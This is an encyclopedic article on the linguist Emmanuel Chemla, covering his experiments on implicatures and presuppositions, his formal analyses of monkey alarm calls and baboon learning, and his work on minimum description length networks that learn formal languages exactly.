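# Emmanuel Chemla: from experimental semantics to neural network learnability

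## Who is Emmanuel Chemla, and what did his experiments on meaning show?

Emmanuel Chemla is a French linguist and cognitive scientist who studies how people work out what a sentence means, especially the part its words don't state. He made his career in Paris as a researcher for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS). He is now a research lead at the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses machine learning to study animal communication. In his early work, he used ordinary speakers' judgements to decide between rival theories of meaning. Later he also analysed monkey calls with the linguist Philippe Schlenker and, with Nur Lan and Roni Katzir, studied what neural networks can learn.

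### Career

In 2008 Chemla was publishing from the ENS. On one 2009 paper he listed his affiliations as University College London and the Institut Jean-Nicod, an ENS institute for philosophy, linguistics and cognitive science. On another he listed the Laboratoire de Sciences Cognitives et Psycholinguistique (LSCP), the ENS laboratory that became his long-term base.

The European Research Council awarded Chemla a Starting Grant, for early-career researchers, in its 2012 call. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists him as principal investigator, the CNRS as host and €1,429,030 as the EU's contribution. In the project summary, he criticized experimenters for spending disproportionate effort on one kind of inference, the scalar implicature, and proposed to extend their methods to other kinds.

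It is not entirely clear whether Chemla still holds his post at the CNRS. The Earth Species Project's page *Emmanuel Chemla* refers to the post in the past tense, while undated pages at LSCP and ENS-PSL still list him as a senior CNRS researcher. Either the Paris pages are out of date or he is on leave from the CNRS. None of the three pages gives a date for the move.

### Four kinds of term, and one theory

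Formal semantics is the study of meaning using explicit logical models of when a sentence is true. In such a model, "John read some of the books" is true if John read any of them, even if he read them all. Yet most people who hear the sentence conclude that he didn't read them all. This conclusion is a scalar implicature, an inference they draw because the speaker did not use a stronger word. In the philosopher Paul Grice's classic explanation, speakers should say the most informative thing they believe. "All" would have been more informative than "some", so the speaker presumably thinks "all" is false.

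A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted and still conveys when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. For example, "John knows that he's lucky", "John doesn't know that he's lucky" and "Does John know that he's lucky?" all convey that John is lucky.

In the free choice inference, people conclude from "John may eat an apple or a banana" that he may eat an apple and that he may eat a banana. This is odd because in logic an "or" sentence needs only one true half, so the sentence should be true even if one of the fruits is forbidden.

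How people come to know all this is a question about learning bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. A child who hears "That's a dog" while looking at a spaniel could take "dog" to cover spaniels, dogs or animals, and can't tell from the scene alone which is right.

In early theoretical work, Chemla proposed that one mechanism could produce the three inferences. Standard theories compare a sentence with the alternatives the speaker might have uttered to determine which are logically stronger. In *Projecting Presuppositions with Scalar Implicatures*, Chemla (2008) instead grouped the alternatives by the change that produces them, and required the speaker to take the same attitude to every alternative in a group. Free choice follows from this requirement. Dropping one of the options from "John may eat an apple or a banana"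 gives "John may eat an apple" and "John may eat a banana". If the speaker takes the same attitude to both, they are either both true or both false. They can't both be false, because that would contradict the original sentence, so both are true.

The same step does not wrongly predict that people will infer from "John ate an apple or a banana" that he ate both. Replacing "or" with "and" yields a separate inference that he did not eat both, which blocks the stronger conclusion. The only remaining inference is that the speaker doesn't know which fruit he ate.

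To explain presuppositions, Chemla also had to assume that a word such as "know" groups "he's lucky" with a trivially true statement, so that a speaker who treats the two alike must believe that he's lucky. He offered no independent argument for this assumption and left it to be judged by its predictions.

### "Everybody read some of the books"

Grice's explanation applies to whole utterances. Someone who hears "Everybody read some of the books" notices that the speaker avoided saying "Everybody read all of the books", and infers that at least one person left something unread. Linguists call this position globalism. Localists think that grammar contains a silent counterpart of "only", which can attach inside the sentence, right next to "some". The sentence then means that everybody read some but not all of the books, so nobody read them all. Suppose that nine people out of ten read a few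 books and the tenth read every one. The sentence is true on the globalist reading but false on the localist one. The larger question is whether such inferences come from reasoning about speakers or from grammar itself.

Localists had cited the stronger inference as evidence for localism. Chemla (2009), in *Universal implicatures and free choice effects*, tested whether people draw it only where localism predicts they will. His main comparison was with sentences like "No student read all the books". Here the silent "only" has no effect, because "all" is already the strongest word on its scale, so a localist should not expect people to infer that every student read some. He also tested free choice sentences of both kinds.

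| Sentence | Inference about every student | Globalism predicts it | Localism predicts it | Strength, against the same inference about John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every student read some of the books | None read them all | No | Yes | Weaker |
| No student read all the books | Each read some | No | No | Weaker |
| Every student may have an apple or a banana | Each can choose | No | Yes | No detectable difference |
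| No student has to do both A and B | Each can choose | No | No | No detectable difference |

Sixteen native French speakers aged 18 to 31, none with training in linguistics, took part. They read a sentence and a candidate inference, then set the length of a red line on the screen to show how strongly the sentence suggested the inference. Each of the eight conditions had two items, and each inference about everybody had a counterpart about John as a baseline.

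Scalar implicatures about everybody were clearly weaker than those about John, and the difference was about the same for "no … all" as for "every … some". So the asymmetry that localism predicts did not appear. But free choice inferences about everybody were as strong as those about John, which globalism could not explain. Chemla concluded that both theories were incomplete.

These results are not equally strong. Failing to find an asymmetry in sixteen people who answered two items per condition is weak evidence that there is none. The contrast between free choice and scalar implicature is much harder to dismiss, because the experiment detected a difference that was statistically significant in both positive and negative sentences. Chemla also pointed out that a globalist could derive the strong inference, that nobody read everything, if hearers may change two words at once and compare the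 sentence with "Some student read all the books". Even if that inference had been robust, it would not have proved the localists right.

### Squares, circles and typical cases of "some"

Asking people whether one sentence suggests another presents them with an inference they might never have thought of. Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous used pictures instead. In their 2009 experiment, described in Geurts and van Tiel's *Embedded scalars* (2013), participants read "All the squares are connected with some of the circles" beside a drawing in which one square had lines to every circle. The sentence is false of that drawing on the local reading, but every participant judged it true.

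In *Experimental detection of embedded implicatures*, Chemla and Spector thought the method could have hidden the local reading. The drawings made the crucial difference hard to spot, and a person who notices both a true reading and a false one may charitably answer "true". They drew simpler pictures and asked people to rate how well the sentence fitted each one. Ratings were higher when every item was linked to some but not all of its circles than when a few items were linked to all of theirs. The global reading is true of both pictures, so the ratings should have been the same if hearers had no access to the local reading. The full study, published in 2011, was evidence for localism, whereas Chemla had published evidence against it in 2009.

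Geurts and van Tiel, working from the raw data that Chemla and Spector gave them, offered another explanation based on typicality. Some members of a category are better examples of it than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Similarly, a square with lines to all the circles may be a poor example of a square connected with "some" of them, even for a person who takes "some" to mean "at least one". People would then rate the mixed picture lower without computing an implicature inside the sentence. Cummins, in the commentary *Typicality made familiar*, reports that a measure of this type accurately predicted Chemla and Spector's ratings. The objection is serious because it relies only on a fact about categories that psychologists already accept.

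The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Geurts and van Tiel grant that "some" or "can" sometimes takes on a narrower meaning inside a sentence, as in "It is not just that you can write a reply. You must." They hold that this is a marked option that usually needs contrastive stress, whereas localists hold that it is freely available. Picture ratings can show that people have access to a reading, but not that they prefer it, so even if Chemla and Spector's result fully held up, it would not settle this disagreement.

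Chemla's later work partly answers the objection about typicality by using a different measure. With two colleagues, he put "some" inside an "or" sentence, in a position where reasoning about the whole utterance cannot strengthen it, and recorded reading times and answers to comprehension questions. Readers could still interpret "some" as "some but not all", and a little training made them systematically prefer either the local or the global interpretation. Typicality is less likely to explain these results because participants had no pictures to rate. But pragmatic pressure from the rest of the sentence made the local reading easier to get, which fits a Gricean account.

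### Is free choice an implicature?

In the 2009 results, free choice had looked unlike other scalar implicatures, and one possible explanation was that it isn't one. The leading accounts derived it in two rounds of implicature. The hearer first strengthens each alternative ("Mary is allowed to eat an apple, but not a pear"), then rejects the strengthened versions and concludes that Mary may eat either fruit. If people do this, free choice should take at least as long as an ordinary implicature.

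Ordinary implicatures take time. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck showed in 2004 that people are slower to answer "false" to "Some elephants are mammals", which requires the reading "some but not all", than to answer "true" on the literal reading. Chemla and Bott (2014) adapted that method in *Processing inferences at the semantics/pragmatics frontier*. They told participants that the Earth was about to be destroyed and that zoologists could each save one living creature and engineers one artificial object. Participants then judged sentences such as "Beverly-the-engineer is allowed to save a hammer or a lion". This is true on the literal reading, because she may save the hammer, but false on the free-choice reading, which requires that she be allowed to save the lion too if she chooses it instead.

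The first experiment analysed responses from 44 people at Cardiff University, who each judged 160 sentences, including 40 critical ones. They chose the free choice reading of the critical sentences 66% of the time and judged 93% of the control sentences correctly. On average, free choice answers were 104 milliseconds faster than literal ones. In Bott and Noveck's most comparable experiment, implicature answers were about 600 milliseconds slower than literal ones.

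The 104-millisecond difference means little alone because it was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is more informative, as it allowed free choice to be at most 87 milliseconds slower than the literal reading, far less than 600. In the control sentences, "false" answers were slower than "true" ones. The critical sentences, where "false" was the free choice answer, departed from this pattern in the direction opposite to the one the implicature theory predicts.

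Still, this compares two experiments with different sentences and different participants, who picked their own readings. Chemla and Bott ran three more studies to address these concerns. They trained separate groups on each reading, tested scalar implicatures alongside free choice in the same experiment, and varied the time people had to respond. They concluded from all four experiments that free choice inferences differ from scalar implicatures.

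This was awkward for many theories, including Chemla's own from 2008, which he and Bott listed among the accounts that adapt scalar implicature to explain free choice. These theories could still be right, because reaction times measure effort, and the effort in "some" might come from recalling the missing word "all", whereas the alternatives for "a hammer or a lion" are already in the sentence. Theorists still develop accounts of this kind. In *Rational Speech Acts meet exhaustification*, Champollion, Alsop and Grosu derive free choice by combining a silent "only" with a mathematical model of how speakers and hearers reason about each other.

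### What "no student knows" takes for granted

Chemla got a clearer result with presuppositions. Theorists disagreed about what "No student knows that he is lucky" presupposes. Irene Heim and Schlenker predicted that every student is lucky, and David Beaver only that at least one is. Chemla's 2008 theory matched Heim and Schlenker's prediction for this sentence. In this theory, "know" contributes the alternative "No student is unlucky", which is grouped with a trivially true statement, so the speaker must take the alternative to be true too. "All" contributes no such alternative, so the theory predicts that "No student read all the books" conveys only that at least one student read some of them.

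*Presuppositions of quantified sentences* (Chemla 2009) tested which inferences 30 native French speakers drew from such sentences, in a session of 270 yes-or-no trials. Participants imagined an honest and well-informed teacher saying, for instance, that none of ten students knows that his father will receive a letter of congratulation. Asked whether this suggests that the father of each of the ten will receive one, they said yes 84% of the time. They accepted the weaker conclusion, that at least one father will, 79% of the time, which was not significantly different. With scalar implicatures, as predicted, they accepted the conclusion about everyone less often than the one about at least one person.

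The rest of the data didn't clearly support either side. On average, participants accepted the conclusion about everyone 87% of the time for "each" and "no", but 53% of the time for "less than 3", "more than 3" and "exactly 3". The case of "each" is a baseline, because there the conclusion follows from the sentence itself. If every quantifier carried the same presupposition, whether about everyone or about at least one person, the gap would need further explanation.

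A second experiment, with 10 new participants, graded answers and more quantifiers, confirmed that acceptance depends on the quantifier. It also tested whether this was only because numerical phrases are harder to think about. Participants' accuracy on plain logical inferences with the same quantifiers accounted for less than 10% of the variation. Chemla's theory, which predicts different presuppositions for different quantifiers, fitted much better, with an R² of 0.68 (where 1 is a perfect fit). An account in which presuppositions behave like scalar implicatures reached 0.13.

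The theory's fit to the data deserves some caution because only ten people took part. Also, Chemla says his theory was not yet a serious proposal when he circulated the first version of the experimental work, so part of the data came before the theory that explains it. Geurts suggested to him that the same pattern could arise another way. A phrase like "exactly three students" may bring a subgroup to mind, and hearers may apply the presupposition to that subgroup or to the whole class. It still seems secure that "no" produces the strong inference, and that a theory can't explain the results if it treats all quantifiers alike and adds nothing else.

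### The same inferences without the words

None of this explains why "know" presupposes that its complement is true. Linguists call this the triggering problem. One answer is that speakers memorise, word by word, which part of a meaning is presupposed. If so, they should not divide a new word's meaning this way until they have learned which part is presupposed. Nadine Bade, Schlenker and Chemla tested this in a 2024 study of word learning, whose abstract is on PhilArchive. Native speakers who learned a new word with a complex meaning spontaneously divided that meaning into a presupposed part and an asserted part. They evidently have a learning bias, since the meaning could be divided in other ways or not at all.

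Lyn Tieu, Schlenker and Chemla had already gone further in "Linguistic inferences without words" (2019), where they built sentences with a gesture or a short animation in place of a word. If someone said that a friend will not, and then mimed turning a steering wheel, you would gather that the friend is sitting at the wheel, despite the "not", much as you gather from "John doesn't know that he's lucky" that John is lucky. Participants drew such inferences, called presuppositions, without training, from gestures and animations that had no established meaning as words. They also drew scalar implicatures and two other types of inference that linguists had described for words.

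Tieu, Schlenker and Chemla took this to mean that people sort information into these types by general cognitive procedures rather than by looking the types up in a mental dictionary. The experiment is stronger evidence against dictionary lookup than for general cognitive procedures. The gestures and animations were new, but they appeared in ordinary sentences with ordinary negations and quantifiers, so the grammar of those sentences may have helped people sort the information.

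## What did he and Philippe Schlenker find in animal communication?

In the 2010s, Chemla and Schlenker joined primatologists such as Klaus Zuberbühler to ask whether the methods of formal semantics, including the reasoning behind scalar implicatures, could explain how monkeys use their alarm calls. They found that several puzzling call systems can be described with very simple meanings, together with rules about which call is preferred when several are appropriate. They did not claim that monkeys have anything like human language.

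### The method

Primatologists had already gathered the data in three ways. They noted which calls monkeys give in which natural situations. They played leopard growls or eagle shrieks, or set out model predators, and recorded the calls that followed. They also played calls back to monkeys and watched what the animals did.

Schlenker, Chemla and colleagues (2016), in *Formal monkey linguistics*, proposed to treat all this as evidence about meaning. The analyst lists the contexts in which each call occurs and gives the call a truth condition that makes it "true" wherever it is appropriate. In the simplest system, each call in a sequence is a separate statement, and the sequence is true if all of them are. But then three identical calls would mean no more than one, so the analyst adds an alarm level that must be higher for each further call. A single call requires only an alert, while three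 in a row require an alert of at least level 2.

The last ingredient is the Informativity Principle. A caller should not use a general call when a more specific one is also true, so a hearer can infer from the general call that the specific one is false. Suppose *krak* means "alert" and *hok* means "eagle". A monkey that hears *krak* can conclude there is no eagle. If the only other serious predator around is the leopard, *krak* will often signal a leopard, even though it doesn't mean "leopard".

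This is like the inference from "some" to "not all", except that Schlenker and Chemla's version needs only some mechanism that selects the most specific true call. It does not require monkeys to think about other minds.

### One call in two forests

Their most detailed case was the male Campbell's monkey of West Africa. Its calls include *boom*, *krak* and *hok*, and it can add *-oo* to the last two. A pair of booms at the start of a sequence indicates that there is no predator. *Hok* is mostly an eagle call, and *hok-oo* is a vaguer warning about something overhead. The *-oo* seems to be a separate piece, like a suffix, because it follows a pause of about 0.06 seconds and has a nasal quality that the rest of the call lacks.

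In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where leopards and eagles hunt the monkeys, males use the call *krak* mainly for leopards. On Tiwai Island in Sierra Leone, where nobody has seen a leopard for decades, they use it as a general alarm. *Monkey semantics* (2014) compared two explanations for this difference.

The obvious explanation is that the populations have different lexicons, so that *krak* means "leopard" in Taï and "alert" on Tiwai. But this doesn't easily explain *krak-oo*. On this theory, *-oo* loosens a call's meaning, as "-ish" does in "greenish". *Hok-oo* then means that hearers should be as attentive as they would be for an eagle, whether or not there is one. By the same rule, *krak-oo* in Taï should call for the attention due to a leopard, which comes from below. But the Taï monkeys also give *krak-oo* when they detect eagles. To keep the theory, one has to suppose that Taï has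 two *kraks*, a general one that appears in *krak-oo* and a leopard one that usually appears alone. Some uses of plain *krak* in Taï also seemed unrelated to leopards. If *krak* means "leopard" and *hok* means "eagle", the Taï monkeys misuse *krak* significantly more often than *hok*.

The second explanation gives *krak* the same general meaning at both sites, and derives the leopard use in four steps:

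1. *Krak* means that there is a disturbance, *hok* that there is a disturbance that isn't on the ground, and *krak-oo* that there is a disturbance that isn't a strong one.
2. *Hok* and *krak-oo* are both more specific than *krak*. By the Informativity Principle, a monkey that hears plain *krak* can infer that neither of them applies.
3. What remains is a serious disturbance on the ground. In Taï, that means a leopard.
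4. On Tiwai there are almost no serious ground threats, so the strengthened meaning would almost never be true. An extra rule says not to strengthen a call when the result would be contradictory, so *krak* keeps its general meaning.

The second theory needs only one meaning for *krak*, and the whole system could be innate. It also fits a pattern in other primates, whose calls for ground predators tend to occur in other contexts too, while their calls for aerial predators tend to be specific.

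This explanation has its own problems, though. Monkeys often give *krak-oo* during eagle alarms, shortly after *hok*. *Hok*, once strengthened, indicates a serious threat from above, and *krak-oo* indicates a weak one, so the sequence should contradict itself. Schlenker and Chemla propose that each call reflects how alarmed the caller is at that moment, and that this alarm usually fades. This is plausible, but they had to add it to make the theory fit these sequences. The theory also still needs the monkeys' experience or evolution to reflect the absence of leopards on Tiwai. The comparison therefore shows that a difference in use is not enough to establish a learned dialect, but it does not rule one out.

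### Sequences that may be simpler than they look

Male putty-nosed monkeys have a general alarm call, the *pyow*, and another, the *hack*, which often signals eagles. But a few pyows followed by a few hacks make the group move off. Kate Arnold and Zuberbühler, who discovered this, compared the combination to an idiom such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning can't be worked out from its words.

Schlenker and colleagues doubted that the pyow-hack sequence is an idiom, because the sequences are slow and variable. Monkeys travelled about as far after hearing one pyow and five hacks as after five pyows and one hack, and idioms are rarely that flexible. They proposed instead that a hack means roughly that there is a serious alert involving movement above the ground. They also proposed an Urgency Principle, which requires calls that carry information about a threat to come before calls that don't.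 Hacks about an eagle would therefore come first. When the pyows come first, the movement can't be a threat, and the most common serious movement that isn't a threat is the group's own departure.

This theory can at least be tested against the idiom theory. If it is correct, males might also use pyow-hack sequences for other harmless movement in the trees, for example when they meet another group they don't see as a threat. An idiom meaning "the group is moving" would not be appropriate there. Schlenker and colleagues left this test to future fieldwork and said it was too early to choose between the theories.

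In field experiments by Cristiane Cäsar and colleagues, South American titi monkeys seemed to encode both the type of predator and its location by arranging just two calls, A and B.

| Model predator | Typical sequence | Sequences that fit | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor in the canopy | A repeated | 4 of 5 | The threat from above continues |
| Raptor on the ground | Several As, then Bs | 5 of 7 | Raptors attack from the air, but one on the ground isn't in a position to hunt |
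| Cat in the canopy | One A, then Bs | 4 of 6 | Cats hunt by ambush and are less dangerous once detected |
| Cat on the ground | B repeated | 5 of 5 | There is no threat from above |

Schlenker and colleagues needed only two simple meanings to explain these sequences: A for a serious threat that isn't on the ground, and B for any noteworthy event. The caller uses A as long as it applies, then switches to B. The order of the calls follows the changing danger, so no grammar is needed to encode it, even though the sequences look like a code in which order carries meaning.

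The timing of the calls supports this view. Titi monkeys leave about 1.4 seconds between calls, and in the "raptor on the ground" sequences the first B call comes on average after the twelfth call. If the sequence had meaning only as a whole, a hearer would have to wait about 16 seconds to learn which message it was, which would be strange for an alarm. But the experiments included only 23 sequences, and the explanation depends as much on how cats and raptors behave as on the calls.

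The calls of black-and-white colobus monkeys were harder to analyze with this method. The monkeys produce snorts, roars and snort-roar sequences. If a sequence just adds up the meanings of its parts, snort-roars should occur in fewer situations than snorts alone, but they occur in more. Schlenker and colleagues tried giving both calls very weak meanings and deriving the rest of their meaning from competition between calls, but this made some common series of calls contradictory. They tentatively concluded, "out of lack of imagination", that a snort-roar is a single complex call with its own meaning.

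### Doubts about monkey linguistics

The monkeys' calls may not be very language-like. Hornbills react to the eagle calls of Diana monkeys and ignore their leopard calls, which don't concern them. The birds may just have learned that the call goes with an eagle, as they learn that an eagle's shriek does. A monkey that reacts correctly to another monkey's call could be doing the same. Chimpanzees are more likely to give an alarm about a snake when their companions haven't seen it, but Schlenker and colleagues knew of no such results for the monkeys they studied, so those monkeys' calling might be fairly automatic. Eagles also cause excitement, so it is hard to tell whether a hack call is about eagles or about the caller's excitement.

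Schlenker and colleagues accepted all this but argued that researchers must still first state the conditions in which monkeys use a call, whatever mechanism produces it. Explicit rules make rival statements of those conditions easier to compare. In several cases the analysis requires only that one call be more specific than another, so it works whether the specific call is about eagles or excitement.

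The journal *Theoretical Linguistics* published the article with a set of commentaries. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who had pioneered the experimental study of monkey alarm calls, wrote about the Informativity Principle, and Uli Sauerland wrote about what counts as a sentence. Luigi Rizzi (2016) used a typology of systems based on "merge", the operation that combines two expressions into a larger one in Noam Chomsky's theory, to distinguish the kinds of combination that seem within monkeys' abilities from those that seem beyond them. Robert Berwick, in *Monkey business*, credited Schlenker and colleagues with "a great service" for bringing together much of what was known about primate calls.

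In their reply, *Formal monkey linguistics: the debate*, Schlenker and colleagues denied that their techniques depend too heavily on the categories of human language. They argued that syntax and semantics are general tools. This seems right, since a rule such as "the most specific true call wins" doesn't depend on anything specific to humans. In any case, they had found no complex syntax, as all the clear cases in their article fit the simplest class of formal grammars.

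I think the flexibility of the tools is a bigger worry. An analyst who can choose the meanings, then add competition, urgency and fading alarm, can fit many patterns after the fact. The theories need to predict new observations, as the one about pyows and hacks does.

### Do animals combine meanings?

A system is compositional if the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its parts and a general rule. The simplest rule is to add the meanings together, as if the animal had produced two signals for separate reasons. Linguists call this trivial compositionality, and it is enough for most of the analyses of monkey calls.

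In *A stepping stone to compositionality in chimpanzee communication*, Oña, Sandler and Liebal (2019) studied what happens when chimpanzees combine gestures with facial expressions. When a chimpanzee bared its teeth while stretching out an arm, others were more likely to respond in a friendly way. Adding bared teeth to a bent-arm gesture removed the tendency towards friendly responses. Bared teeth therefore did not appear to have a consistent meaning.

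Cauté and colleagues applied the monkey method to the same data in *Inconsistent effects of components as evidence for non-compositionality in chimpanzee face-gesture combinations?* (2024). They first separated the responses by rank. Subordinate animals responded in a friendly way 72% of the time and dominant ones 29%. When the gesture came without a facial expression, dominant animals were friendly in 22% of responses to a stretched arm and 50% of responses to a bent arm. This makes sense if chimpanzees stretch an arm to ask another animal to approach and bend it to beg, because a dominant animal is unlikely to come when called but may be willing to help.

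They then wrote out three complete systems. One assigns every combination its own meaning, so it can fit any data and explains little. Another just adds meanings together and treats bared teeth as a signal of submission, but dominant animals bare their teeth too. In the third, bared teeth signal fear, and a rule like the Informativity Principle applies. Bared teeth then mean "fear of you" with a stretched arm and plain fear with a bent one, so the same expression can have opposite effects while keeping one basic meaning.

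This shows that the original data don't rule out compositionality, which is all that Cauté and colleagues set out to show. It is not good evidence that chimpanzees have it. The team chose meanings partly because they could explain the data, and acknowledged that other meanings are more typical in the literature. The data were also limited. They included only eight bent-arm gestures that dominant animals made without a facial expression, and most of the statistical models were too complex for so little data.

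Berthet and colleagues have since applied Schlenker's distinction between trivial and nontrivial compositionality to wild bonobos, according to Zuberbühler's comments for the Science Media Centre in Spain.

Chemla has also studied the question in the laboratory, where experimenters can control what the animals learn. In *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* (Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues, 2022), he and his co-authors tested whether baboons can represent something like "not blue". The baboons learned to associate a blue patch with all blue objects, and also to associate such a patch with everything that wasn't blue. They took this as evidence that baboons can combine negation with another concept.

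In a later, less encouraging study, Reboul, Claidière and colleagues trained baboons to match pictures by shape or colour, depending on a symbol. Chemla was not a co-author, but two of the co-authors had also worked on the negation study. In three of the four experiments, the baboons showed no sign of applying the rule beyond the combinations they had memorised. In the fourth, they relearned faster when the rule stayed the same. So baboons may be able to form a negative category without being able to use symbols productively, which is much of what makes compositionality useful to people.

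### Baboons and the shape of word meanings

Human words tend to have "connected" meanings, which have no gaps in the middle. Languages have words for dogs but not for "cars or basset hounds". The same holds for quantities, where "between three and five" is connected but "three or seven" skips the numbers in between. If children expect connected meanings, they have far fewer hypotheses to consider when they hear a new word, and this bias could have shaped the vocabularies of human languages. But people might instead acquire the bias from growing up with connected words.

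Chemla, Isabelle Dautriche, Brian Buccola and Joël Fagot tested this on 25 baboons in 2019. The baboons had to sort displays of coloured circles into two categories, with feedback after each choice. The correct category depended on the proportion of circles of a given colour. Some rules were connected, such as "between 40% and 80% red", and others had a gap, such as "around 30% red or 100% red". The task was as close as possible to one that people had already done.

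The baboons learned the connected rules more easily, as people had. *Constraints on the lexicons of human languages have cognitive roots*, the paper that reports the experiment, concludes that these regularities have similar roots in other species. The result is good evidence that the bias doesn't require language, since baboons have none, but weaker evidence that the bias shaped human vocabularies, because it doesn't show how a preference in individual learners would spread through a language. It also doesn't show that the bias is specific to words, since any learner that expects similar things to belong together would find a category with a gap harder to learn.

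### At the Earth Species Project

For the monkey analyses, people had to listen to recordings and label each call. At the Earth Species Project, Chemla has worked on models that could do part of this work. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with 19 others, introduces a benchmark and a training dataset for models that answer questions about animal sounds in ordinary language.

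Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could identify the species or the type of call. Models trained on animal sounds were already much better at this than general ones. On an established set of bird recordings, the project's NatureLM-audio model identified the species correctly 57% of the time on average, while the general audio model Qwen3-Omni did so about 1% of the time. But researchers who study animal behaviour also need to measure sounds, count calls, compare them and work out their order. They may need a model to recognise a new type of call from a few examples. BEANS-Next tests these abilities, and existing models of both kinds did poorly on them.

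The training dataset, ROOTS, has 44 million pairs of audio and text, drawn from 6.5 million clips. Few recordings have exact labels for when each animal calls, so Plachouras and colleagues also built artificial scenes from real calls, in which they knew when each call occurred. They trained a separate version of NatureLM-audio for each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, and performance improved substantially in all four. These models identify and describe sounds but do not determine what a call means, which was the aim of the monkey research.

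## Can neural networks learn an exact grammar?

Chemla came to neural networks with questions he had already asked about people and monkeys. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) trained one network to send messages that helped another pick out an object. The messages fell into distinct clusters, as words do, but they weren't compositional. In *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, Guerin and Chemla (2023) tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, and three similar models could identify which of two words names the broader category. On average, the models reversed 45% of the pairs, and they tended to treat "because" like "therefore".

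Chemla's main work in this area, with Lan and the Tel Aviv University linguist Katzir, is about whether a network can learn a simple rule exactly instead of approximating it. Lan, the first author of most of these papers, defended his thesis in May 2024, according to LINGUAE, a research group at the Institut Jean-Nicod.

### Where counting breaks down

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. One of the simplest, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb and aaabbb. Anyone who has worked out the rule can apply it at any length. A network usually learns by reading example strings one symbol at a time and predicting the next symbol. It can predict well at the lengths in its training data without having learned to count.

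The standard example is the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as memory. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav showed that an LSTM can in principle count without limit. But when they trained LSTMs on strings with n up to 100, the networks were accepting incorrect strings by n = 256. Limited numerical precision doesn't explain this, because even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger values.

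So the right solution exists, but training doesn't find it. Chemla and his colleagues argue that the objective, the score that training is meant to improve, is wrong. Many researchers instead blame the training method for getting stuck.

### Minimum description length

Standard training minimises a network's prediction errors. The minimum description length principle (MDL) also counts the size of the network. It selects the network G that minimises

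|G| + |D:G|

Here |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:G| is the number needed to write down the data D using the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a symbol given probability 1 takes none. Minimising |G| alone would give a tiny network that predicts badly, and a huge network could minimise |D:G| by memorising its examples.

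Suppose the probability of each n is P(n) = 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ, so that at each step there is a 70% chance of another a and a 30% chance of stopping. In the string aaabbb, each a takes 0.51 bits to encode and the first b takes 1.74 bits. A network that counts can then predict the other two b's and the end of the string with certainty, so they add no bits. The total is −log₂(0.3 × 0.7³), or about 3.28 bits.

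A network that can't count can do no better after each b than assign a 70% probability to another b and 30% to the end of the string, so the same string takes 6.05 bits to encode. Counting saves about 2 bits per string on average, or roughly 1,000 bits in a sample of 500. Under MDL, a counter is therefore worth including for that sample if it adds fewer than about 1,000 bits to the network's description. In a sample of ten strings, it would save only about 20 bits, and the network without a counter would probably give the shorter total description.

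### Evolving small networks

Penalising a network for its size dates back at least to 1993, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp minimised the encoding length of a network's weights, the numbers by which its connections multiply their signals. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues also let the whole structure of the network change.

They wrote out each network as a string of bits, which lists its units and, for each unit, the function it applies to its input, its outgoing connections and any constant it adds. Simple functions take fewer bits. Passing the input on unchanged takes none, for example, while a step function takes 8. The weights are fractions, and a weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 437/1000 takes 41. So a very precise weight takes many bits even if it is small.

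The usual training method, gradient descent, can't handle this score. It adjusts the weights in small steps in whichever direction reduces the error, but description length jumps as fractions change, so there is no smooth slope to follow. Gradient descent also can't add or remove units. Lan and his co-authors instead used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random networks, repeatedly compares two of them and replaces the one with the worse score with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation might add a unit, remove a connection or change a weight. Each run evolved 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, so it scored about three billion mutated copies.

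For most languages, they trained on samples of 100 and 500 strings, in which n never exceeded 22, and tested on roughly the next thousand values of n. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations and reported the one with the best test result, which gave those networks an advantage. The table shows the results for the larger training sets. Dyck-1 is the language of correctly matched brackets, and Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket.

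| Task | MDL network | Best standard network | Proof for inputs of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 99.8% | Yes |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100% | 99.8% | Yes |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 99.9% | 99.8% | No |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100% | 99.9% | Yes |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100% | 98.9% | Yes |
| Dyck-1 | 100% | 10.8% | Yes, for which symbols may come next |
| Dyck-2 | 99.3% | 89.0% | No |
| Adding binary numbers | 100% | 79.4% | Yes |

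The 99.8% scores are less impressive than they look. For the languages with n in their names, accuracy covers only the steps where the next symbol is fully predictable. A network that kept predicting b and missed the end of every aⁿbⁿ string would also score about 99.8%, because the test strings contain about 500 b's on average. For the Dyck languages, where a new bracket can always open, accuracy is the share of steps where the network gave almost no probability to forbidden symbols.

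The proofs are possible because the networks are small. The network for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, whose value rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. When it returns to zero, the output for b also drops to zero, so only the end of the string has any probability. Lan and his co-authors worked out the value of every unit at each stage of a string, for any n. This showed that the probabilities are always correct to within one part in a million, which no finite test could establish.

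Some of the proofs establish less than others. The Dyck-1 proof covers which symbols are allowed but not how likely they are. In the true language, the chance of a new opening bracket is always 30%, but the network's probability for one falls as more brackets are open. The network for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ is essentially exact where the next symbol is certain, but its other probabilities can be off by as much as 0.2. None of the proofs shows that another run of the search would find the same network.

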